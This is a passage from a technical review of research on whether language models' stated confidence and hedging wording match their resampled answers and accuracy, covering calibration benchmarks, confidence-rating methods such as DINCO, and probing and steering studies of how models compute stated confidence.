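The stated number was better calibrated than sample agreement in 12 of the 15 comparisons when the model gave one guess, and in 14 when it gave four. Calibration on TruthfulQA was still poor.

These results also imply that the models were unfaithful, because if their stated confidence had equalled their sample agreement, both would have had the same calibration error. The stated confidence was mostly better calibrated, probably because post-training had made the agreement too high, an error that a faithful model would have repeated. Either quantity can be useful even if the two don't match. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which has no correct value to check against, and confidence as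 a belief that an answer is correct, which researchers can score.

Part of the comparison depends on the sampling settings. Tian and colleagues sampled the Claude models with nucleus sampling at the default threshold of 0.7, which would raise the agreement for "1912" from 0.6 to 0.67. Claude's sample agreement may therefore have looked more overconfident than it would have if they had sampled from the model's own probabilities.

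The stated numbers improved discrimination much less than calibration. Tian and colleagues measured discrimination by discarding the least confident answers and averaging the accuracy of the rest over all cut-offs. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, this average was 0.950 with sample agreement, 0.937 with stated confidence in one guess, and 0.959 with stated confidence in four guesses. For Claude 1, it fell from 0.915 with sample agreement to 0.839 with one guess and 0.814 with four.

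Calibration also depended on how the model was asked for its confidence. GPT-3.5's calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131 when it gave its confidence in a second turn, and letting it reason before it answered reduced the error only to 0.110.

Phrases worked about as well as numbers once the researchers had assigned each phrase a probability. The models chose from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". When the probabilities came from a survey of 123 people, GPT-4's error on TruthfulQA was 0.241. When the researchers instead used the accuracy of GPT-4's answers to other questions where it had chosen the same phrase, the error fell to 0.082. Even an uninformative score can be recalibrated this way, so the improvement mainly shows that the ordinary reading of the phrases was wrong for this model on these questions.

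Xiong and colleagues used harder material, from eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, symbolic puzzles, law and ethics. When they asked for an answer and a confidence together, most of the numbers lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers suggest that models imitate how people write about confidence. The average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and the average AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.63.

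One of their results shows that a confidence score can have a low calibration error and still be useless. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, correctly answered 93.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer, right or wrong. Its ECE was just 0.064, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance.

Sample agreement was much better at picking out mistakes. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC over five datasets was 0.56 for a number stated after step-by-step reasoning, 0.65 for the format with several guesses and 0.73 for agreement among five samples. On the maths problems, sampling raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93. The calibration errors were closer together, at 0.25, 0.18 and 0.19 in the same order. The two papers' results are therefore more consistent than their abstracts suggest. Listing several guesses can make stated confidence about as well calibrated as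 sample agreement, or better, but in these older models it was worse at picking out mistakes on reasoning problems. On professional law questions, sample agreement had an AUROC of only 0.66.

Xiong and colleagues also combined the two signals. In one method, GPT-4 listed several guesses in order on each of five runs, and the researchers calculated the probabilities that best fit those orderings. If 1912 came before 1913 in four of the five lists, for example, 1912 would count as four times as probable. Averaged over six datasets, this method had an ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for plain agreement. AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.676 compared with 0.669.

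### Rating rival answers separately

A model may state high confidence that the answer to a question is 1912 and, in a fresh conversation, state high confidence that it is 1913. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) attributes this to suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little information about a topic, including a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. The paper's method, DINCO, measures this effect and corrects for it.

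The model first writes some distractors, which are rival answers such as "1913" and "1908". It then rates each answer in a separate conversation. The corrected confidence in the main answer $c_0$ is

$$f(c_0) = \frac{v(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; v(c_0) + \sum_{c} w_c\, v(c)\right)}$$

where $v$ is the model's rating of an answer. The weight $w_c$ comes from a natural language inference model, and is low for distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. If the ratings for 1912, 1913 and 1908 are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and all the weights are 1, the total is 2.0 and the corrected confidence in 1912 is 0.45. The maximum in the formula leaves the rating alone if the total is below 1, since the model may rightly doubt every candidate. DINCO then averages the result with sample agreement. With an agreement of 0.6, the final score would be about 0.53.

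The model has to rate each candidate in a separate conversation. If it rates them all in one list, it can adjust the percentages to add up to 100, which hides the inconsistency.

To test the idea, Wang and Stengel-Eskin added up Qwen3-8B's ratings of ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The total tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong, which fits their account, though it was close to zero on some of those questions. The correction assumes that suggestibility inflates the ratings of all the rival answers to a question by the same factor, which can only be roughly true.

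The table gives ECE, then AUROC. DINCO normally uses P(True), the model's true-or-false judgement of its answer, as the rating. The last row instead uses stated percentages, which someone without access to token probabilities would have to rely on.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.409, 0.617 |
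| Several guesses with stated probabilities | 0.341, 0.604 | 0.338, 0.632 | 0.535, 0.566 |
| Sample agreement | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.220, 0.750 | 0.170, 0.748 |
| DINCO | 0.097, 0.879 | 0.089, 0.786 | 0.088, 0.762 |
| DINCO with stated percentages | not tested | 0.161, 0.605 | 0.079, 0.697 |

Asking for several guesses was the most successful format in the earlier study by Tian and colleagues but among the worst here, so its benefit evidently depends on the model and the questions. DINCO improved calibration everywhere, but without token probabilities it ranked answers less well than plain sample agreement. On TriviaQA, agreement fell short of DINCO even with 100 samples per question, so rating rival answers helps in a way that more sampling doesn't.

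A model's confidence ratings can also be unfaithful to its samples by favoring a different answer. For each of 1,000 questions, Wang and Stengel-Eskin picked two answers from ten candidates: the one that Qwen3-8B was most likely to write and the one that it rated most likely to be correct. These matched on only 592 questions. For example, "1912" might be the most frequent answer while "1913" gets the highest rating. Rescaling all the ratings in the same way could not fix this mismatch.

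### Stated confidence in newer models

Recent frontier models do much better on some tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July 2026. Its 200 unpublished four-option questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt asked for an answer with a probability and explained that 25 meant a guess.

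Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall with a Brier score of 0.143, so it must have stated higher confidence, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, had the worst score, 0.367. It nearly always stated either about 25% or more than 80%.

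More reasoning seemed to help. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Some of that improvement may come from higher accuracy, which also lowers the Brier score. On the unknowable questions, the better models were underconfident. They stated about 25% confidence but chose the right option more often, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. The same study's human score of 0.105 comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

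*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) also reports encouraging results, on telling photographs from AI-generated portraits. Most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, but the leading models of July were nearly calibrated. Their Brier scores were 0.070 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.073 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.098 for the best model in June. Their confidence was also more informative, with an average gap of 12.4 points between confidence on right and wrong answers, up from 7.8.

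However, good calibration on one task doesn't carry over to others. Three studies tested versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Task | Stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detecting AI-generated portraits | 0.1 points |
| Answering questions as an agent | about 16 points |
| Resolving open mathematical conjectures | 51 points |

The middle row comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on almost every question. In the easier of two conditions, its stated confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more levels of confidence.

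For the last row, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave the Ultra version of the model 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, and it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, while stating 10% for every conjecture would have given about 0.09. It tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved. Conjectures that are still open tend to be hard, because mathematicians have already tried to solve them, and the model's estimates did not allow nearly enough for this.

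Models also overestimate their chance of success on computing tasks. Before taking any action, agents in *Blind Spots* (2026) estimated their chance of completing a command-line task. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, every model's estimates fell, but by less than its success rate did.

A model's stated confidence can be too low or too high. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) asked models to guess who wrote a text and state their confidence. The Claude models understated theirs, and Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with an average confidence of 43%.

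In the worst case, models are more confident when they are wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge an author's age, a task on which writing style can mislead. For five of them, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. Sending only their low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would catch no more errors than sending a random selection, and possibly fewer. Lowering all the confidence scores would not fix this, because it is a failure of discrimination as well as calibration. The result comes from a single task that seems well suited to fooling models, so it is weak evidence about stated confidence in general.

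Prompts can reduce overconfidence, at least in recent models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that judge texts, for example by deciding whether a summary is faithful to its source. Hsiao warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for "true", then for "false", before deciding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this prompt cut the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.038 and spread the stated scores more evenly. It lowered accuracy in older models but not in newer ones.

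Hsiao found that the warning, combined with ordinary reasoning, already gave most of the improvement in calibration. Every model gets the warning, whether or not it is true of that model. It could make calibration worse for a model that understates its confidence, as Claude did when identifying authors.

All these results for newer models concern accuracy, so a poor result shows poor calibration, but the model's stated confidence may still match its samples. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol might give the same wrong answer to an agent question in every draw. A stated confidence of 98% would then closely match its samples but still be badly overconfident. Only resampling the same questions could show how often this happens.

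### Flat wording over split samples

A model that isn't asked for a number can express doubt only through its wording. Yona and colleagues compared that wording with how often the model's resampled answers agreed, using the faithfulness measure on which a flat "It was 1912" scores 0.6 and a fitting hedge scores near 1. They tested three Gemini models (Nano, Pro and Ultra), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on questions typed by Google users and on PopQA, a question set that includes many questions about obscure people and works.

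When asked plainly, the models did not hedge at all, although no model's average sample agreement on PopQA exceeded about 0.8. The table shows the range of faithfulness scores across the five models. These scores weight every level of sample agreement equally, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5.

| Instruction | PopQA | Google questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
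| Be only as specific as your knowledge allows | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge if uncertain | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if uncertain, with four worked examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70, which is still below the 0.75 that a model would get by saying "fifty-fifty" after every answer. Adding examples lowered Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA to 0.53 but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.58 to 0.63. Plots of individual answers show that even in two of the best cases, the strength of the hedges was only weakly correlated with sample agreement. The models hedged on some answers that were consistent across samples and did not hedge on some that varied.

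The low scores in the second row are not as bad as they look, because the measure can't reward a model for giving a vaguer answer instead of hedging. If a model replaces "1912" with "in the 1910s", only the single "1908" contradicts its answer, so its agreement rises to 0.9, and stating the answer flatly scores 0.9 instead of 0.6. But on this weighted average, a model that states every answer flatly scores 0.5 however high its agreement is.

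The scores also leave out replies that gave no answer. The share of such replies rose from 1% under the plain instruction to 10% under the instruction to hedge if uncertain. Declining to answer is arguably a faithful response to an even split, so excluding these replies may make the models look slightly worse than they are.

When a question has one right answer and a model's sampled answers disagree, stating each answer without hedging is a failure of calibration as well as faithfulness. At most six of the ten railway station answers can be right, but a reader who takes each reply at face value would believe all ten. This argument applies to random samples, but not necessarily to the greedy answers that Yona and colleagues scored, because a model's greedy answer could be right on every question even if many of its random samples are wrong.

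### Judging hedges by the model's own usage

Models may use hedges consistently but differently from people. If a model's answers include "perhaps" whenever 90% of its samples agree, people will misread the hedge, but someone who knew this pattern could recover the right number. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, May 2026) tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets.

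They define the meaning of a hedge as the average sample agreement of the sentences in which the model uses it:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,:\,E \in s} \mathrm{conf}(s)$$

Here $E$ is a phrase such as "I think", $S$ is the number of sentences that contain it, and $\mathrm{conf}(s)$ is the share of resampled replies that don't contradict sentence $s$. MIC stands for marker internal confidence. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with $\mathrm{conf}(s)$ values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the phrase has an MIC of 0.8. Sentences without a hedge form their own category. The models were prompted to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, and the analysis includes only hedges that appeared at least ten times.

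The table shows some of the results. Each error is the average difference between a hedge's value and the agreement of new sentences that contain it. Spread is the standard deviation of the hedges' values on a dataset, divided by their mean. Rank correlation measures how similar the order of the hedges is from one dataset to another.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedges only |
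|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Hedges have fairly stable values within a dataset, but the values shift when the questions change. The correlation that makes the order of the hedges look stable falls sharply for four of the five models when unhedged sentences are removed, so most of the apparent consistency comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A reader can learn something from the presence of a hedge, but much less from whether it is "probably" or "possibly".

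The values are also close together. If a model's hedges average 0.8, a spread of 0.2 means that a typical hedge is only 0.16 from that average. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest spread, 0.08, and some of the lowest errors. These low errors aren't very impressive, because the agreement behind a hedge is easy to predict when it is about the same for every hedge.

A narrow spread might simply mean that the models' answers rarely vary. Liu and Cohan reply that sample agreement ranged from 0 to 1 on most tasks. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a few unstable answers can produce that range even if nearly all the rest are stable.

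The shift between datasets partly tracks how hard each dataset is for the model. For several models, the value of a given hedge had a correlation above 0.6 with the model's accuracy on the dataset. For example, "probably" might go with an agreement of 0.9 on easy trivia but 0.6 on hard science questions. To interpret the word, a reader would need to know how hard the questions are for the model, which most readers don't know.

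Liu and Cohan also tried telling the model in its system prompt that it has good access to its own uncertainty. In earlier work, this had made hedges match sample agreement better when they were interpreted as people read them. But when hedges were interpreted by how the models themselves use them, the prompt made them harder to tell apart, and the spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B.

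The study is evidence of a failure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on how people interpret hedges. The models' wording still carried some information about correctness, because wrong answers tended to come with hedges that indicated lower confidence.

### Describing the whole answer distribution

A percentage or a hedge applies to one answer. A fuller reply would cover several possible answers, such as "most likely 1912, possibly 1913, and there is a small chance it was 1908". *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write such summaries of their own answer distributions.

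Under the SelfReflect metric, a good summary of a model's answers is as informative as the answers themselves. The experimenter samples 50 answers, then draws another from the same model and hides one of its words, as in "It opened in ___". A second language model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the 50 samples and once after reading only the summary. The score is the distance between the two sets of predictions, averaged over many words and questions, so lower is better. If the samples include both 1912 and 1913 but the summary mentions only 1912, the second model will give 1913 too little probability and the score will be worse.

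In tests on summaries of known quality, the metric ranked a good summary above one that left out some possibilities or details in 94% of cases. Its rankings agreed with those of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

Kirchhof and colleagues then tried several ways of producing a summary, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows the average scores, multiplied by 1,000. QwQ and Qwen3 are models that reason before writing a summary.

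| Model | One ordinary answer | Asked for all the possibilities | Reasons first, then summarizes | Summarizes 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B | 96 | not applicable | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 103 | not applicable | 104 | 89 |

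For the larger models, asking for all the possibilities gave a worse description of the answer distribution than one ordinary answer did, and reasoning made the description even worse. One ordinary answer is a strong baseline because it is the best possible summary when all the samples agree, which happened on half of the questions for Qwen2.5 72B.

To find out what went wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues compared that model's summaries with its samples. On 36% of the questions, the summary offered several answers although all the samples gave the same one, as if the model had answered "1912" ten times and then added "or possibly 1913". The models can list plausible alternatives, but the list doesn't reliably match the answers they would give. An ordinary answer errs the other way, since it mentions only one possibility on the 46% of questions where the samples contained several.

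With the samples in their context, however, all but the smallest model in the table wrote summaries that were better than a single answer. In one comparison, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its samples scored 88 and people's scored 90. The models' summaries also mentioned the right answer more often, on 76% of questions in one dataset compared with 71% for ordinary answers. Generation took about three times as long.

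These scores measure only faithfulness, because SelfReflect doesn't check the answers against the truth. A model that can describe its answer distribution after reading 20 samples has the vocabulary to express doubt and can follow the instruction to do so. But given the samples, the model only has to summarize a text, as it could with another model's answers. Its failure without them could mean that the network has no estimate of its answer distribution before it writes, or that it has one and doesn't use it in the Assistant's reply. The wording of the replies isn't enough to determine which is true.

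## What happens inside a model when it states its confidence

A network may compute an estimate of its own uncertainty but then not use it, or override it, when it states its confidence. To find out whether the estimate exists and how it affects the output, researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes to produce each token. They need a copy of the network to do this, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

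### Training a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that every layer adds to. It computes the logits for the next token from the hidden state after the last layer. Probes take hidden states as input.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hidden states carry information about correctness. The model answers a few thousand questions. The researcher marks each answer right or wrong and saves the hidden state at a fixed layer and token, such as the last token of the answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for a linear probe:

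$$p(z = 1 \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $z$ equals 1 for a right answer, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to fit the marks. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's output depends only on how far a state lies along that direction. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions.

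If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers contains information about correctness, but the network may not use that information. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. For example, it might learn from the marks that questions about provincial railways are hard and give them all a low score.

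To check for this, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words and lengths of questions and answers. The classifier was close to chance at predicting whether a model would change its answer (AUROC 0.56) or get its second answer right (0.59). A stricter check compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to a measure of question difficulty when predicting correctness across questions, but still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

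### Predicting the spread from a single pass

A probe can also predict how much a model's answers would vary, and training it requires no answer key. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, saved the hidden state from one greedy answer to each question, then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that made each group as uniform as possible, and trained a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden state. Because the threshold depends on the set of questions, the railway station question, at 0.90 nats, might count as high in an easy set and low in a hard one.

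The probes worked on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They worked even on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. So the network has some information about the spread of its answers in advance, as Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration requires. But a high-or-low label is much coarser than the split between 1912, 1913 and 1908, and these probes don't show that the network has that split in a usable form.

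Kossen and colleagues also found that their probes detected wrong answers on new tasks better than probes trained on correctness did. They suggest that the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model and therefore easier to read from its activations than truth, which depends on the outside world. Drawing ten samples still worked better than the probe, but took about ten times as much computation.

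### Probes compared with stated confidence

Stated confidence can be close to useless even when a probe on the same model works well. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, though only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the entropy of the first token's probabilities. Probes at six combinations of layer and token scored between 0.62 and 0.84.

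Probes are also often better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts to which the model gave a 93% probability were right 70% of the time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar advantage for probes on reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters.

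These calibration results favor the probes, because probes learn from answers already marked right or wrong and stated confidence does not. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) made a fairer comparison. Two probes had ECEs of 0.141 and 0.125, compared with 0.130 for answer frequency. After the researchers recalibrated every score using marked answers, the scores based on the model's output generally had lower calibration errors than the probes. The gap in discrimination is better evidence of unused information, because rescaling a model's stated numbers can't improve how they rank its answers.

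Like resampling, the probes in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* did not detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers an explanation: hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, and a false association can trigger the same recall process as a true one. If many documents mistakenly gave 1912 as the station's opening year, recalling "1912" might produce hidden states much like those for a correct date. Tan and colleagues' probes did beat chance on repeated errors, so probes can probably detect some of them.

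### How small a push changes the answer

Probes only observe a model, but researchers can also intervene by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the smallest added vector that changes an answer as a measure of uncertainty.

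They begin with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a hidden state makes the model likely to say. At the last token of the prompt, they take the top word at each of the last ten layers and pick the most frequent one. They then push all ten layers towards or away from that word:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_\ell \rVert}\,\mathbf{v}_\ell$$

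Here $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ is the word's direction at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the push as a fraction of the hidden state's length. They raise $\alpha$ in steps of 0.01 until the meaning of the answer changes. The answer "1912" is fragile if a 2% push turns it into "1913", and robust if a 30% push leaves it unchanged.

In three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, right answers took larger pushes on average. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the averages were 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. Across the models and five datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, so the method is no better than many scores that take less computation. But combining it with sample agreement worked better than sample agreement alone in all 15 cases, raising the AUROC from 0.653 to 0.752 for Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA. Ten samples at a temperature of 0.7 often agree completely, and the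 size of the push can still distinguish between such answers. Combining the method with token probabilities helped less, and made results worse on medical questions. The smaller benefit is unsurprising, since token probabilities already reflect how close the second-best answer is.

Komanduri and colleagues then trained the models on text about particular people and things. Llama's accuracy on questions about them rose from 11% to 55%. Where Llama's answer changed from wrong to right, the average push needed to change the answer rose from 0.040 to 0.072. It fell slightly for answers that stayed wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average push rose by 0.018 on questions about subjects it had trained on and by 0.016 on questions about other subjects, so most of the first rise can't come from new knowledge.

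### When the model works out its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model produces its stated confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break and a request to rate confidence in the answer, and ended with a colon. The network might compute the rating at that final colon, or it might assess the answer as soon as it has processed it, store the result at a nearby token, and retrieve it later. The hidden state at a token depends only on the text up to that token, so an assessment stored at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

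They intervened at both places, with the token after the line break as a control.

| Intervention | Line break | Final colon | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards high or low confidence | Rating moves, mostly at layers 21–25 | Rating moves, mostly at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Blank out the answer, then restore one hidden state | Rating partly recovers | Rating almost fully recovers | No recovery |
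| Insert the hidden state from a question with a different rating | Rating moves towards the other question's | Same, at later layers | No such shift |

In the last row, which is the most persuasive, the question and answer in the text stayed the same, but the rating fell when the line break's hidden state was replaced with one from a low-confidence question. States from questions with similar ratings had no such effect, so the line break's hidden state must hold information about confidence as well as about the answer's content.

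The researchers then cut connections between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. About 10% of ratings changed when the final colon could not draw directly on the question or the answer, no more than in the control. About 21% changed when the colon could not draw on the line break, and about 20% changed when the line break could not draw on the answer. The latter effect came through earlier layers. The network therefore seems to assess the answer first and retrieve the assessment later. Most ratings did not change after each cut, so there are probably other routes as well. The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

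The stored assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Interventions just before the answer, at the token whose hidden state produces the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence.

This suggests a fairly simple reason for unfaithfulness. In the railway station example, the hidden state just before the answer largely determines the split between 1912, 1913 and 1908. The stated confidence would come from a later state, which the network computes after "1912" is in the text. The model would then rate how well that year fits the question, without using the probabilities that produced it. Such a rating can still be useful. Gemma's rating had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability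 of the answer's tokens.

### Are accuracy and stated confidence separate directions?

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the directions that two probes use in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe predicts how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 samples. The other predicts the confidence the model states when it rates a question without answering it. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

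The cosine of the angle between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular. In a space with several thousand dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so these two were about as unrelated as random directions.

Perpendicular probes can still carry the same information if they use different parts of the hidden state that always rise and fall together. To test for this, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence, and removed them from the hidden states. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72–96% without the confidence directions. The overlap is therefore small but not zero.

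The angle also depends on how the researchers measure it. When they compared average hidden states instead of probe weights, the cosine reached +0.26 for a prompt that asked only for a rating, and −0.63 for one that asked for a rating followed by a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning, which is doubtful because they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

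Adding a multiple of the confidence direction raised Llama's average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Directions from base models also changed stated confidence in their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training had not removed this part of the mechanism.

Miao and Ungar used steering to make the stated number match the accuracy probe's prediction for each question. On maths problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. They conclude that models contain this information but fail to express it in their stated confidence. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain a good estimate of accuracy and that a researcher can make the output match it. It doesn't show that the network could use the estimate by itself, because steering towards another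 model's estimate might work just as well.

Evidence from training supports their conclusion more directly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to state calibrated confidence, which reduced its average overconfidence from 52 to 4.5 percentage points. Its confidence fell much more on wrong answers than on right ones, which suggests that the training strengthened the link between hidden states and stated confidence in the late layers.

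*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) found a similar mismatch between a model's wording and the spread of its answers. The uncertainty in the wording also corresponds to a direction in the model's hidden states, but it often disagrees with semantic entropy, which measures that spread. Combining predictions of the two helped to detect false answers, so each carries some information that the other lacks.

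### Components that push confidence up

A model might also have a good internal estimate that other parts of the network override. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model rated a wrong answer highly, the researchers replaced it in the dialogue with the correct answer and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones fell. In the cases where it fell sharply, they traced which parts of the network were responsible.

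Cutting 3,000 of each network's more than 500,000 internal connections removed 74–79% of its bias toward high numbers. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across datasets.

Steering the top ten components improved calibration. The table shows results at the steering strength with the lowest ECE.

| Model and questions | ECE before and after | Brier score before and after |
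|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492, 0.111 | 0.430, 0.130 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570, 0.020 | 0.495, 0.161 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281, 0.188 | 0.310, 0.263 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171, 0.074 | 0.265, 0.242 |

A model that always stated its overall accuracy would have a Brier score of at most 0.25. On MMLU, the steered Qwen model still scored worse than 0.25, and the Llama model scored barely better. Steering lowers inflated confidence, but the MMLU results give little evidence that it uncovers a hidden estimate of which answers are right. In a check on Qwen2.5-7B, steering similar components reduced ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

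One of the control experiments suggests a different role for these components, which is to respond to whether the answer is the model's own and hardly at all to whether it is true. Replacing Qwen's wrong answer with the correct one lowered its preference for high numbers by 8.5 logits. A different but plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.7 logits, and an unrelated phrase by 8.7.

A perfectly faithful model would do something similar, though Zhao and colleagues treat this as a sign of a fault. If 60% of a model's sampled answers are "1912" and 30% are "1913", its confidence should fall when someone replaces "1912" with "1913", even if the station opened in 1913. The fault is that the model's confidence in its own answer starts too high.

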